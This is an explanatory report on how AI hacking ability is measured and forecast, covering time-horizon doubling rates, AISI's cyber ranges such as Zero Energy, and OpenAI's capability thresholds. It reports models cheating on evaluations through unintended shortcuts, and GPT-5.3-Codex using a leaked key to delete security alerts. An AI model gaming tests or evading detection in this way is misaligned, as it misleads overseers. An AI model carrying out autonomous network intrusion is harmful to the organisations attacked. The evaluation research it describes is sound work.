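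A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a one-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some one-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

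The horizon also depends on the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it as the task length at which a model's average success rate equals the chosen percentage, with the average taken over tasks of that length from a specified population. The same model can therefore have a horizon of hours on software tasks and minutes on hacking tasks.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

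To get a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ *b*. If the best model's horizon rises from 15 minutes to an hour in a year, it has doubled twice, or once every six months. Researchers normally leave out small, cheap models because they would lower the line without adding information about the most capable ones.

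On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of percentage barely changed the doubling time.

The curves for individual models don't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so that part of the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

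Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every capable model's horizon will be too long. The models also share any errors in the human times, so these partly cancel in the slope. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same.

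Errors that vary with task length don't cancel. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 15 minutes to four hours, which is four doublings. If the testers time the four-hour tasks correctly but rate the 15-minute tasks at 3.75 minutes, they will count six doublings and report a doubling time that is a third too short. Something like this probably happened when METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench Verified time estimates seemed to be too low by the largest factor for the easiest problems.

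Even if human times were measured perfectly, doubling a model's time horizon may not take the same amount of improvement at every length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't guarantee that models are improving steadily. With hacking tasks, difficulty may level off at other lengths, or not at all.

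### Peters's five benchmarks

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking. Peters combined four existing tests with one of his own. He was a software engineer who paid for the project himself, and he called the paper a rough research note, written mainly for his own learning.

| Test | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
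| CyBashBench: very short command-line tasks, written by Peters | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, with some tasks timed by hand |
| NL2Bash: turning plain English into commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates, with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF: beginners' capture-the-flag challenges | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates, with AI help |
| NYU CTF: university contests | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates, with AI help |
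| Cybench: professional contests | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Fastest team in the original contest |

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. The horizon on METR's software tasks was about ten times as long.

In an exchange with a reader, Peters agreed that his human times could be a significant reason for the low horizons. The Cybench times are "first bloods", the time the fastest team took to submit the flag, and many of the teams were among the best in the world. He also used these times as a guide when estimating times for the other challenges. If ordinary professionals would have taken five times as long on every task, the horizon would have been 30 minutes instead of six.

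If the recorded times were too short by the same proportion for every task, the doubling time would not change. But the error may be larger for long tasks, because a team can divide a ten-hour challenge among its members but can't divide a five-second command. In that case, true progress was faster than one doubling every five months.

Peters listed other weaknesses. Each model attempted each task only once, and on the capture-the-flag challenges it could use its tools only 15 or 25 times. The challenges were public, so he was almost certain that some models' training data included them. This could steepen the trend if newer models were trained on more of the published solutions. An AI model also graded the command-line answers, and may have made mistakes.

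About two-thirds of the tasks were command-line exercises of four minutes or less, and few were long, so a handful of lucky successes on longer tasks could change a strong model's horizon. The small model o4-mini narrowly beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to chance. He hadn't classed o4-mini as a leading model, so his trend line leaves it out even though it had the longest horizon.

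The early part of the line is the weakest. Seven models define the trend, and none came out between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn GPT-4 and other models of the period. Peters didn't run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on the capture-the-flag challenges and gave them zero, which he thought was fair. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 would have been about 0.03 seconds. No task in the set is nearly that short, so this end of the line depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

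### Lyptus's ten professionals

Peters then set out to fix the study with Jack Payne, who led the new work. Peters announced plans to run each model three to five times on each task, pay for professional time estimates, and add two tests, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, that use real vulnerabilities in real software. All his longer tasks had previously come from hacking contests. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* later advertised paid work for security professionals, with tasks matched to their skills.

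The resulting study by Lyptus Research, the group that grew out of this work, drew on 291 tasks and ten professionals. The Decoder reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours when given two million tokens per task.

Starting from a three-hour horizon, a year of growth gives seven hours if the horizon doubles every 9.8 months and almost 13 if it doubles every 5.7 months. If progress sped up in 2024, the 9.8-month figure averages a slow period with a fast one and is a poor guide to future growth. But the apparent acceleration depends on the early horizons, which are hard to measure.

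GPT-2 shows how hard it is to place models that could barely do any of the tasks. Lyptus's chart, as The Decoder describes it, starts with GPT-2 at 30 seconds, almost a thousand times as long as the horizon implied by Peters's trend. Going from 30 seconds to three hours takes about 8.5 doublings, compared with more than 13 on Peters's line up to mid-2025 alone. Most of the difference between Peters's doubling time of five months and Lyptus's of 9.8 must therefore come from how the two treat these weak models. The doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 leaves them out, which is a good reason to prefer it for recent progress.

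The studies also differ on the length of the horizon. Counting back eight months from three hours at Lyptus's recent rate gives a little over an hour in June 2025, when Peters measured six minutes. This comparison is rough. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter on AI research, the 2026 models were above Lyptus's trend lines, so counting back from them exaggerates the earlier horizon. Still, a gap of around tenfold is large. Lyptus used slower human times and gave the models a more generous budget, and these changes could both have contributed.

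Yet the two studies found similar recent doubling times, about 5 months and 5.7 months. This supports METR's view that the slope is more reliable than the level, but only modestly, because Peters's figure covers a longer period and the studies share a researcher and several tests.

Evaluators can also use time horizons to compare groups of models. Lyptus found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. That lag equals one doubling time, so at any date the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed model could handle.

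### AISI's narrow suite

AISI calls its main set of hacking tasks narrow because each covers a limited skill, such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), in a self-contained setting. The tasks range from ones for people with some technical experience but little security knowledge to ones for experts. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

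AISI mainly reports 80% horizons, which are shorter than the 50% horizons in the other hacking studies. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons in hacking, as METR found in its own tests, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be 64 to 96 minutes. Comparing its 16-minute 80% horizon with Lyptus's three-hour 50% horizon for later models would make progress look far too fast.

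In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Two later models exceeded both trends. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. AISI's account doesn't include the start date for the November estimate. If that estimate included older models, some of the difference between the two estimates may come from the choice of period, as it does in Lyptus's study.

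AISI tested how far the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single model has much effect on it. This test can't detect errors in the tasks, which all the models share. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those six. Each one a model fails lowers its success rate on the longest tasks by 17 percentage points.

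METR's tasks provide a partial check on AISI's result. AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's data and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The tasks came from a different organisation and covered software more broadly, so an unusual batch of hacking tasks is unlikely to explain AISI's result. But many of the same models appear in both trends, and both would be inaccurate for ordinary work if models do better on tidy, self-contained tasks than on messy ones.

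### What a constant budget buys

AISI estimates a model's horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which requires failures as well as successes. If a model solved every task in the suite, up to the longest at 12 hours, AISI couldn't tell whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. A simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keep horizons measurable by causing enough failures to fit the curve. Using the same cap each time also lets AISI compare new models with old ones.

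The drawback is that AISI's horizons understate the models' ability, perhaps by a lot, as the ten-month gain from Lyptus's larger budget suggests. They are best read as a measure of what a model can do on a small budget with basic equipment.

A token cap also favors models that use fewer tokens. Suppose a model uses 400,000 tokens for each hour that a task would take an expert, and reaches the cap after a little over six hours' worth of work. A successor that is no better at hacking but needs only half as many tokens can get through more than 12 hours' worth, and its measured horizon may double. Using fewer tokens saves money for anyone who pays by the token, but it is different from learning to find vulnerabilities that the older model could never have found.

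METR instead adapts its setup to each model. Before the test, staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix any faults that cause needless failures. After the runs, they check that the model had enough tokens. These steps bring METR's horizons closer to what each model can do, but its trend also includes any improvement in scaffolds. That makes it better than AISI's trend for judging what someone with good tools could do at each date, but worse for isolating progress in the models themselves.

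AISI can also use its constant conditions for other comparisons. In a later test with 70 of the narrow tasks, it gave every model five attempts per task with the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. If GLM-5.2 had received a larger budget than those two, its lag behind them would have looked shorter than it was.

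### Seven models at several budgets

Testers who can do more runs can use several budgets. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models at different budgets on two cyber ranges. One was the corporate network with its 32-step attack, and the other involved a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in factories and power plants.

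With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, each generation of models did better than the one before, so the rise from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 came from the models. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the test.

If the 59% increase applied to Opus 4.6 on the corporate network, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. That would be 13.9 steps more than GPT-4o's average of 1.7 at 10 million tokens. But the two models differ by only 8.1 steps when both have 10 million tokens, so the other 5.8 would come from the extra tokens.

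If newer models make better use of a large budget, that division depends on the order of the changes. Some invented results show why.

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| Newer model | 8 steps | 12 steps |

The total gain from top left to bottom right is eight steps. If the model changes first, it adds four steps and the extra tokens add another four. If the tokens are added first, they add one step and the new model adds seven. Both calculations are correct, because the newer model's advantage is larger at the large budget. A test at only the small budget would therefore understate how much the models had improved for a well-funded attacker. Recent models gain more from higher limits, so testers have a strong reason to publish all four numbers.

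As in AISI's budget study with Irregular, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens. Evaluators can therefore estimate results at budgets between those tested, but an attacker could use more than 100 million tokens.

Steps are a less convenient unit than human time because they aren't equally long. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the study estimated would take an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. By that estimate, the steps the model completed average 16 minutes each and the ten it didn't complete average 48 minutes. A model that went from 11 steps to 22 would therefore not necessarily be twice as capable, and a model that stopped at 22 could improve a good deal before completing another step.

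The estimates of human time are also uncertain. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview gave 20 hours for the same range instead of 14. On a time-horizon graph, that difference would be half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at AISI's February rate.

The industrial range showed much less progress. The newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three. These models were the first to complete any of the steps reliably, so there was hardly any earlier progress to calculate a rate from. AISI has only two ranges, so it derives time horizons from the much larger narrow suite instead.

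## How well have the fixed-task trends forecast?

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI had estimated that the best models' 80% horizon was doubling every eight months (in November 2025) and then every 4.7 months (in February 2026). AISI cautions that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But a government preparing for more capable models has to make some assumption about the coming year, and the obvious way is to extend the curve.

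### A projection from Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about 6.2 months before it announced Mythos Preview. AISI put Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the projection for the day of the announcement is:

16 minutes × 2^(6.2 ÷ *d*)

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Projected 80% horizon on 7 April 2026 | 27 minutes | 40 minutes |
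| Date when the horizon would reach eight hours | January 2029 | August 2027 |

Mythos Preview then solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, solved five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time when AISI removed it.

Bad luck can't explain a miss this large. If success falls with task length about as steeply as METR found for software tasks, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes should solve an eight-hour task 25% to 37% of the time. Its chance of solving six such tasks would be below 0.3%, assuming the tasks are independent.

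Projecting from a single model is crude, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line. But even starting from twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the faster trend would have reached only 80 minutes by April.

AISI's check on its February estimate didn't indicate that the projection would miss. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would put the projection between 38 and 46 minutes. A forecaster who took that as the range of likely outcomes would have been far too confident, because this kind of check can't show whether the next model will follow the same slope.

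Confidence intervals have the same weakness. METR's original interval for the doubling time on software tasks was 166 to 240 days, but AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, from METR's data since late 2024. The interval allowed for errors in the data but not for a change of pace. METR's separate estimate of 143 days for models from 2024 was much closer, so a forecaster would have done well to rely on the most recent data.

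### Six tasks at the top of the suite

The spring results show that the projections were too low, but they aren't enough to determine the right figure. A model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks would solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8^6), so a perfect score on the six doesn't by itself quite establish that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is longer than eight hours. It is strong evidence that the model's 50% horizon is longer than eight hours, because a model that solves half of such tasks would solve all six less than 2% of the time.

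The upper limit is even less certain. Suppose the six tasks each take an expert ten hours, and the curve has a steepness (β) of 1. A model with an 80% horizon of 20 hours would solve all six about 49% of the time, and one with a horizon of 200 hours about 93% of the time. Ten times the horizon makes six successes less than twice as likely, so solving all six does little to distinguish the two models. This uncertainty is visible in AISI's chart, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as having a vertical scale that runs up to four days and very wide spreads for the two new models.

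The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has measured few of them. If the tasks take experts four hours instead of eight, the results support a horizon of only four hours. That would still be six times the 40 minutes the faster trend projected, so errors in the human times are more likely to have exaggerated the miss than to have created it.

AISI couldn't calculate a horizon without the token cap, but the cap means that some of the remaining failures happen because models run out of tokens. GPT-5.5 could do the sixth long task, but not always within 2.5 million tokens. In the summer, AISI reported that raising such caps changes both how capable each model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move. The 4.7-month figure is therefore a rate for models on a small token budget, and an attacker with more money might have seen a different one.

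AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model reaches a flag by a shortcut that the designers overlooked, the tester credits it with a long task that it didn't really do, and so overestimates its horizon.

Longer tasks would restore the measurement for a while, but calibrating twenty 40-hour tasks by timing three experts on each would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Another jump like the one in April could make those tasks too easy to measure progress within months.

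### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

If we take the six successes as proof of an eight-hour horizon, Mythos Preview arrived almost 17 months before the faster trend would have predicted. On Epoch AI's hacking index, it was about seven months ahead of trend. That estimate draws on many more tasks, so a lead of several months is better supported than one of almost 17 months.

On software tasks, AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. One extra model can't move a fitted line very far, so Mythos Preview could still have been a large jump. But the small change is a reason for caution about treating the hacking result as a new pace for AI in general.

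In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Projections depend heavily on which is true. If the true 80% horizon was two hours in April, a year later it would be almost 12 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months, but 32 hours with a doubling time of three months. The narrow suite was poorly suited to distinguishing between these cases because its longest task takes 12 hours.

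### Two ranges in five weeks

AISI's two cyber ranges left more room for improvement. In its first tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. It got stuck on sections involving ordinary computers, so the test didn't show what it could do with industrial equipment.

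By mid-May AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) notes that these attacks begin after the intruder has gained initial access to the network, so none of the models had to break in from outside.

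The doubling from three successes to six is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would complete three or fewer out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is more persuasive, because no run in AISI's earlier study had got past three of the seven steps. That record gave no basis for predicting a full solution within a few months.

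The two checkpoints are also hard to place on a timeline, because they share a name but have different scores. A trend normally gives each model one release date and one score. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change its estimates. Plotting only the first version misses some progress, while plotting the best version at the original release date places that progress too early.

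AISI changed the human time for The Last Ones from 14 hours to 20. This didn't affect its published trend, because AISI doesn't use the ranges to calculate doubling times.

In April, AISI warned that test environments without defences would soon fail to separate the best models or show trends. That forecast did well, since about five weeks later one model had completed both of AISI's ranges, though not on every attempt.

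### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted route to the goal. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design.

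The fictional company carries out sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, its network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for corporate work, network management and research. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a workstation for administrators, and runs software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details. It has to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can reuse to log in. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints.

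| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap on AISI's narrow tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

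Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives a similar account. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that solved it, had been available since September.

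The models did have unplanned help from a fault in the range's router. It let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected servers directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning the attack began as if the intruder were already inside.

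AISI presumably made its prediction about the range it thought it had built, but the models solved an easier one, so the missed prediction is less clear-cut than the headlines suggest. The models might have solved the intended version too, since they still had to find their own way through a hardened network without passwords, but the break-in from outside remains untested.

The range also had no security staff watching for intruders, and no human or AI responded to attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they worked poorly in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI regards the results as a lower bound, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn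 of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### A new range is a snapshot

Zero Energy compares three OpenAI models under seemingly similar conditions, so it is more informative than a single demonstration, but it can't show a rate of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The level of ability it requires therefore lies between the two models, but GPT-6 Astra could be just above that level or far beyond it.

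On The Last Ones, AISI could count how many of the 32 steps a failed attempt had completed. A range without a planted route is more realistic and lets models choose their own path, but it has no such list of steps. Testers therefore find it harder to say how close a failed attempt came.

The Last Ones and Zero Energy don't form a series either, because they differ in their defences, their goals and where the attacker starts. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the new tests show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The Astra models probably are better, given how much harder Zero Energy is by design. But AISI's published comparison on Zero Energy includes only OpenAI's models, so it can't show how much better they are than Mythos Preview. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow down. AISI would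 need at least three results on a common scale to show an acceleration, and two different ranges can't provide them.

Saturation therefore pushes safety-motivated evaluators to move to harder targets, as security companies do once AI has beaten the old ones. Among commercial evaluators, Irregular says many tests of specific hacking tasks are starting to saturate and has turned to longer scenarios, and XBOW's white-box test became too easy at about the same time as AISI's narrow suite.

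The time needed to build a test makes the problem worse. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons would have roughly doubled during the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. If designers aim just beyond the best current model, newer models will have caught up by the time the range is ready. Designers therefore have to forecast what models will be able to do by then, but the test is supposed to help provide that forecast.

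AISI could still use Zero Energy to start measuring a trend. It could run older models such as Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, and the Astra models on The Last Ones, so that the two ranges have models in common. It could also track the cost of a solution. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, although both had perfect scores, so cost can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do. Cost depends on the token prices developers set as well as on skill, but the number of tokens or the time taken could serve as a check.

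AISI plans to test models from other companies and to change the range. The next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These are sensible fixes, but they will make the new results hard to compare with November's unless AISI reruns at least one of the Astra models.

### Were the trends still useful?

Every one of the trends had the direction right. Both of AISI's projections were closer than a forecast that the best horizon would stay at 16 minutes. How much of the progress they predicted depends on the size of the April jump. A rise from 16 minutes to eight hours is 4.9 doublings, and the faster trend predicted 1.3 of them, or about a quarter. If Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lead is right, models made about 13 months of progress in six, so a trend would have predicted nearly half of it.

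In May, AISI said the data didn't show how the pace would change, when models would reach particular thresholds, or how they would perform against defended systems. It also pointed out the small number of long tasks. Outsiders can work out how wrong the projection was, which they couldn't do with a list of successful attacks.

AISI revised its trends only partly in public. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months stayed internal until May, when AISI published it together with the results that had already exceeded it. Before Mythos Preview appeared, outsiders could see only the slower and less accurate of the two trends. The prediction about Zero Energy also seems to have become widely known only after it had failed. If evaluators published such expectations beforehand,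 others could score their forecasting record.

The forecasts were also too slow each time. AISI's February estimate was faster than its November one, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the February estimate, and models compromised Zero Energy sooner than expected. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. Outside AISI, the leading models of February 2026 were already above Lyptus's trend lines. These are few cases, and many involve the same models, so they don't prove that the next forecast will also be too low. But a planner would have reason to treat the fitted rate as the slow end of a range rather than the middle.

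One forecast based on fixed tasks can't be judged yet. AISI used its existing tests to place two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind comparable closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cites a lag of four to six months and expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Adding four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives a date between January and April 2027. However, GLM-5.2 was matching closed models from before the April jump. If that jump was unusually large, open models may take longer to catch up.

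### Did security companies see it coming?

Irregular's results are the best candidate for an earlier warning. Irregular reported the jump on its hardest private tasks in late 2025, when AISI's slower estimate was still current. Those results gave readers good reason to suspect that progress was speeding up, as did AISI's February estimate. But Irregular didn't report a doubling time that anyone could extend to April.

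XBOW's published figures allow a projection like the one for AISI. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the odds of finding a vulnerability in XBOW's test doubled about every 3.7 months. Extending that trend to 7 April predicts a miss rate of 13%, while XBOW's results imply about 10% for Mythos Preview. That puts the model only about six weeks ahead of the trend. The Decoder describes an XBOW chart showing odds of nearly 11 to 1 for the model, but even that would put it less than three months ahead.

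This looks like a much better forecast than AISI's, but nobody could have made it in time, because XBOW published the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 later in April, after Mythos Preview was public. The line also passes through only two points, and XBOW may have tested the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. The exercise mainly shows how much a model's lead over the trend depends on the test, since Mythos Preview was weeks ahead of one trend and more than a year ahead of another.

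In May 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that within a year Mythos "will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. He seems likely to be right, but he named no test or score for checking the prediction and didn't base it on a series of measurements.

Commercial results could also lead a reader to expect too little. Irregular found a sharp rise in GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability but concluded that it didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because FrontierCyber tests individual products, while AISI's range was a whole network with an accidental opening.

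## What do governments and developers need from these measurements?

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and whether to release the model. In December, the NCSC had to advise British organisations on how soon attackers might have a comparable model that nobody could withdraw. Each decision needs a different kind of measurement.

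To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer needs to know its ability on one date. This doesn't require older models' scores, but the tester must put enough effort into elicitation to rule out hidden ability. A decision to release or restrict a model depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already get, so the tester has to run it and the models already available under the same conditions. Advice on how long defenders have to prepare requires a rate of improvement, or at least a lag between models, so it needs results for successive models.

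Suppose a new model breaks into 40 of 100 test networks, which exceeds its developer's threshold of 25. If a free model already breaks into 38 of the same networks, withholding the new one would barely inconvenience attackers. These two results aren't enough to predict when a free model will break into 80.

### High, as a precaution

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the High level by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

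Rising scores gave OpenAI some warning. GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In December, OpenAI said that some upcoming models might reach the High capability level and that it was preparing safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

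OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or avoid discovery. It tested exploit-finding with professional capture-the-flag challenges, automation with its own cyber ranges, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It considered success on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one.

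| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range scenarios | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion | 52% | 53% |

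Only the results on simulated networks improved much. Yet OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, the skill it associates with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be luck. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, a difference of about three runs separated a model that needed extra safeguards from one that didn't.

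Irregular's tests gave little reason to raise the classification. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges. It also scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking on network attacks (86% against 100%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 80%). However, Irregular used a different scaffold for at least one of the older models.

OpenAI had good reason not to be reassured, because failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to pass it. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all 16 scored attempts at a scenario in which it had to avoid detection software. A model with a 17% chance of success per attempt would fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a success rate that high. An attacker with such a model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16 attempts.

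Better elicitation might raise the success rate further. Irregular allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 rounds per challenge and restarted it when it gave up, but any test covers only the methods the tester thought of. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular acknowledged that finding the most the model could do in the long scenarios might require other scaffolds and elicitation methods.

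The detection scenario also shows that a threshold test and a trend may need different scoring. In an early attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts to finish. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI removed the key, and the model failed after that. Counting the early success would distort a comparison with models tested after the repair. But real companies also leave keys in logs, so the success is relevant to a threshold test of whether the model could attack one.

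OpenAI also adds range scenarios from one release to the next. This would make a trend across releases unreliable unless OpenAI reran the older models on the new scenarios. But the additions make the tests more useful for judging whether a model has reached a threshold if the new scenarios are closer to the attacks the threshold describes.

### How OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

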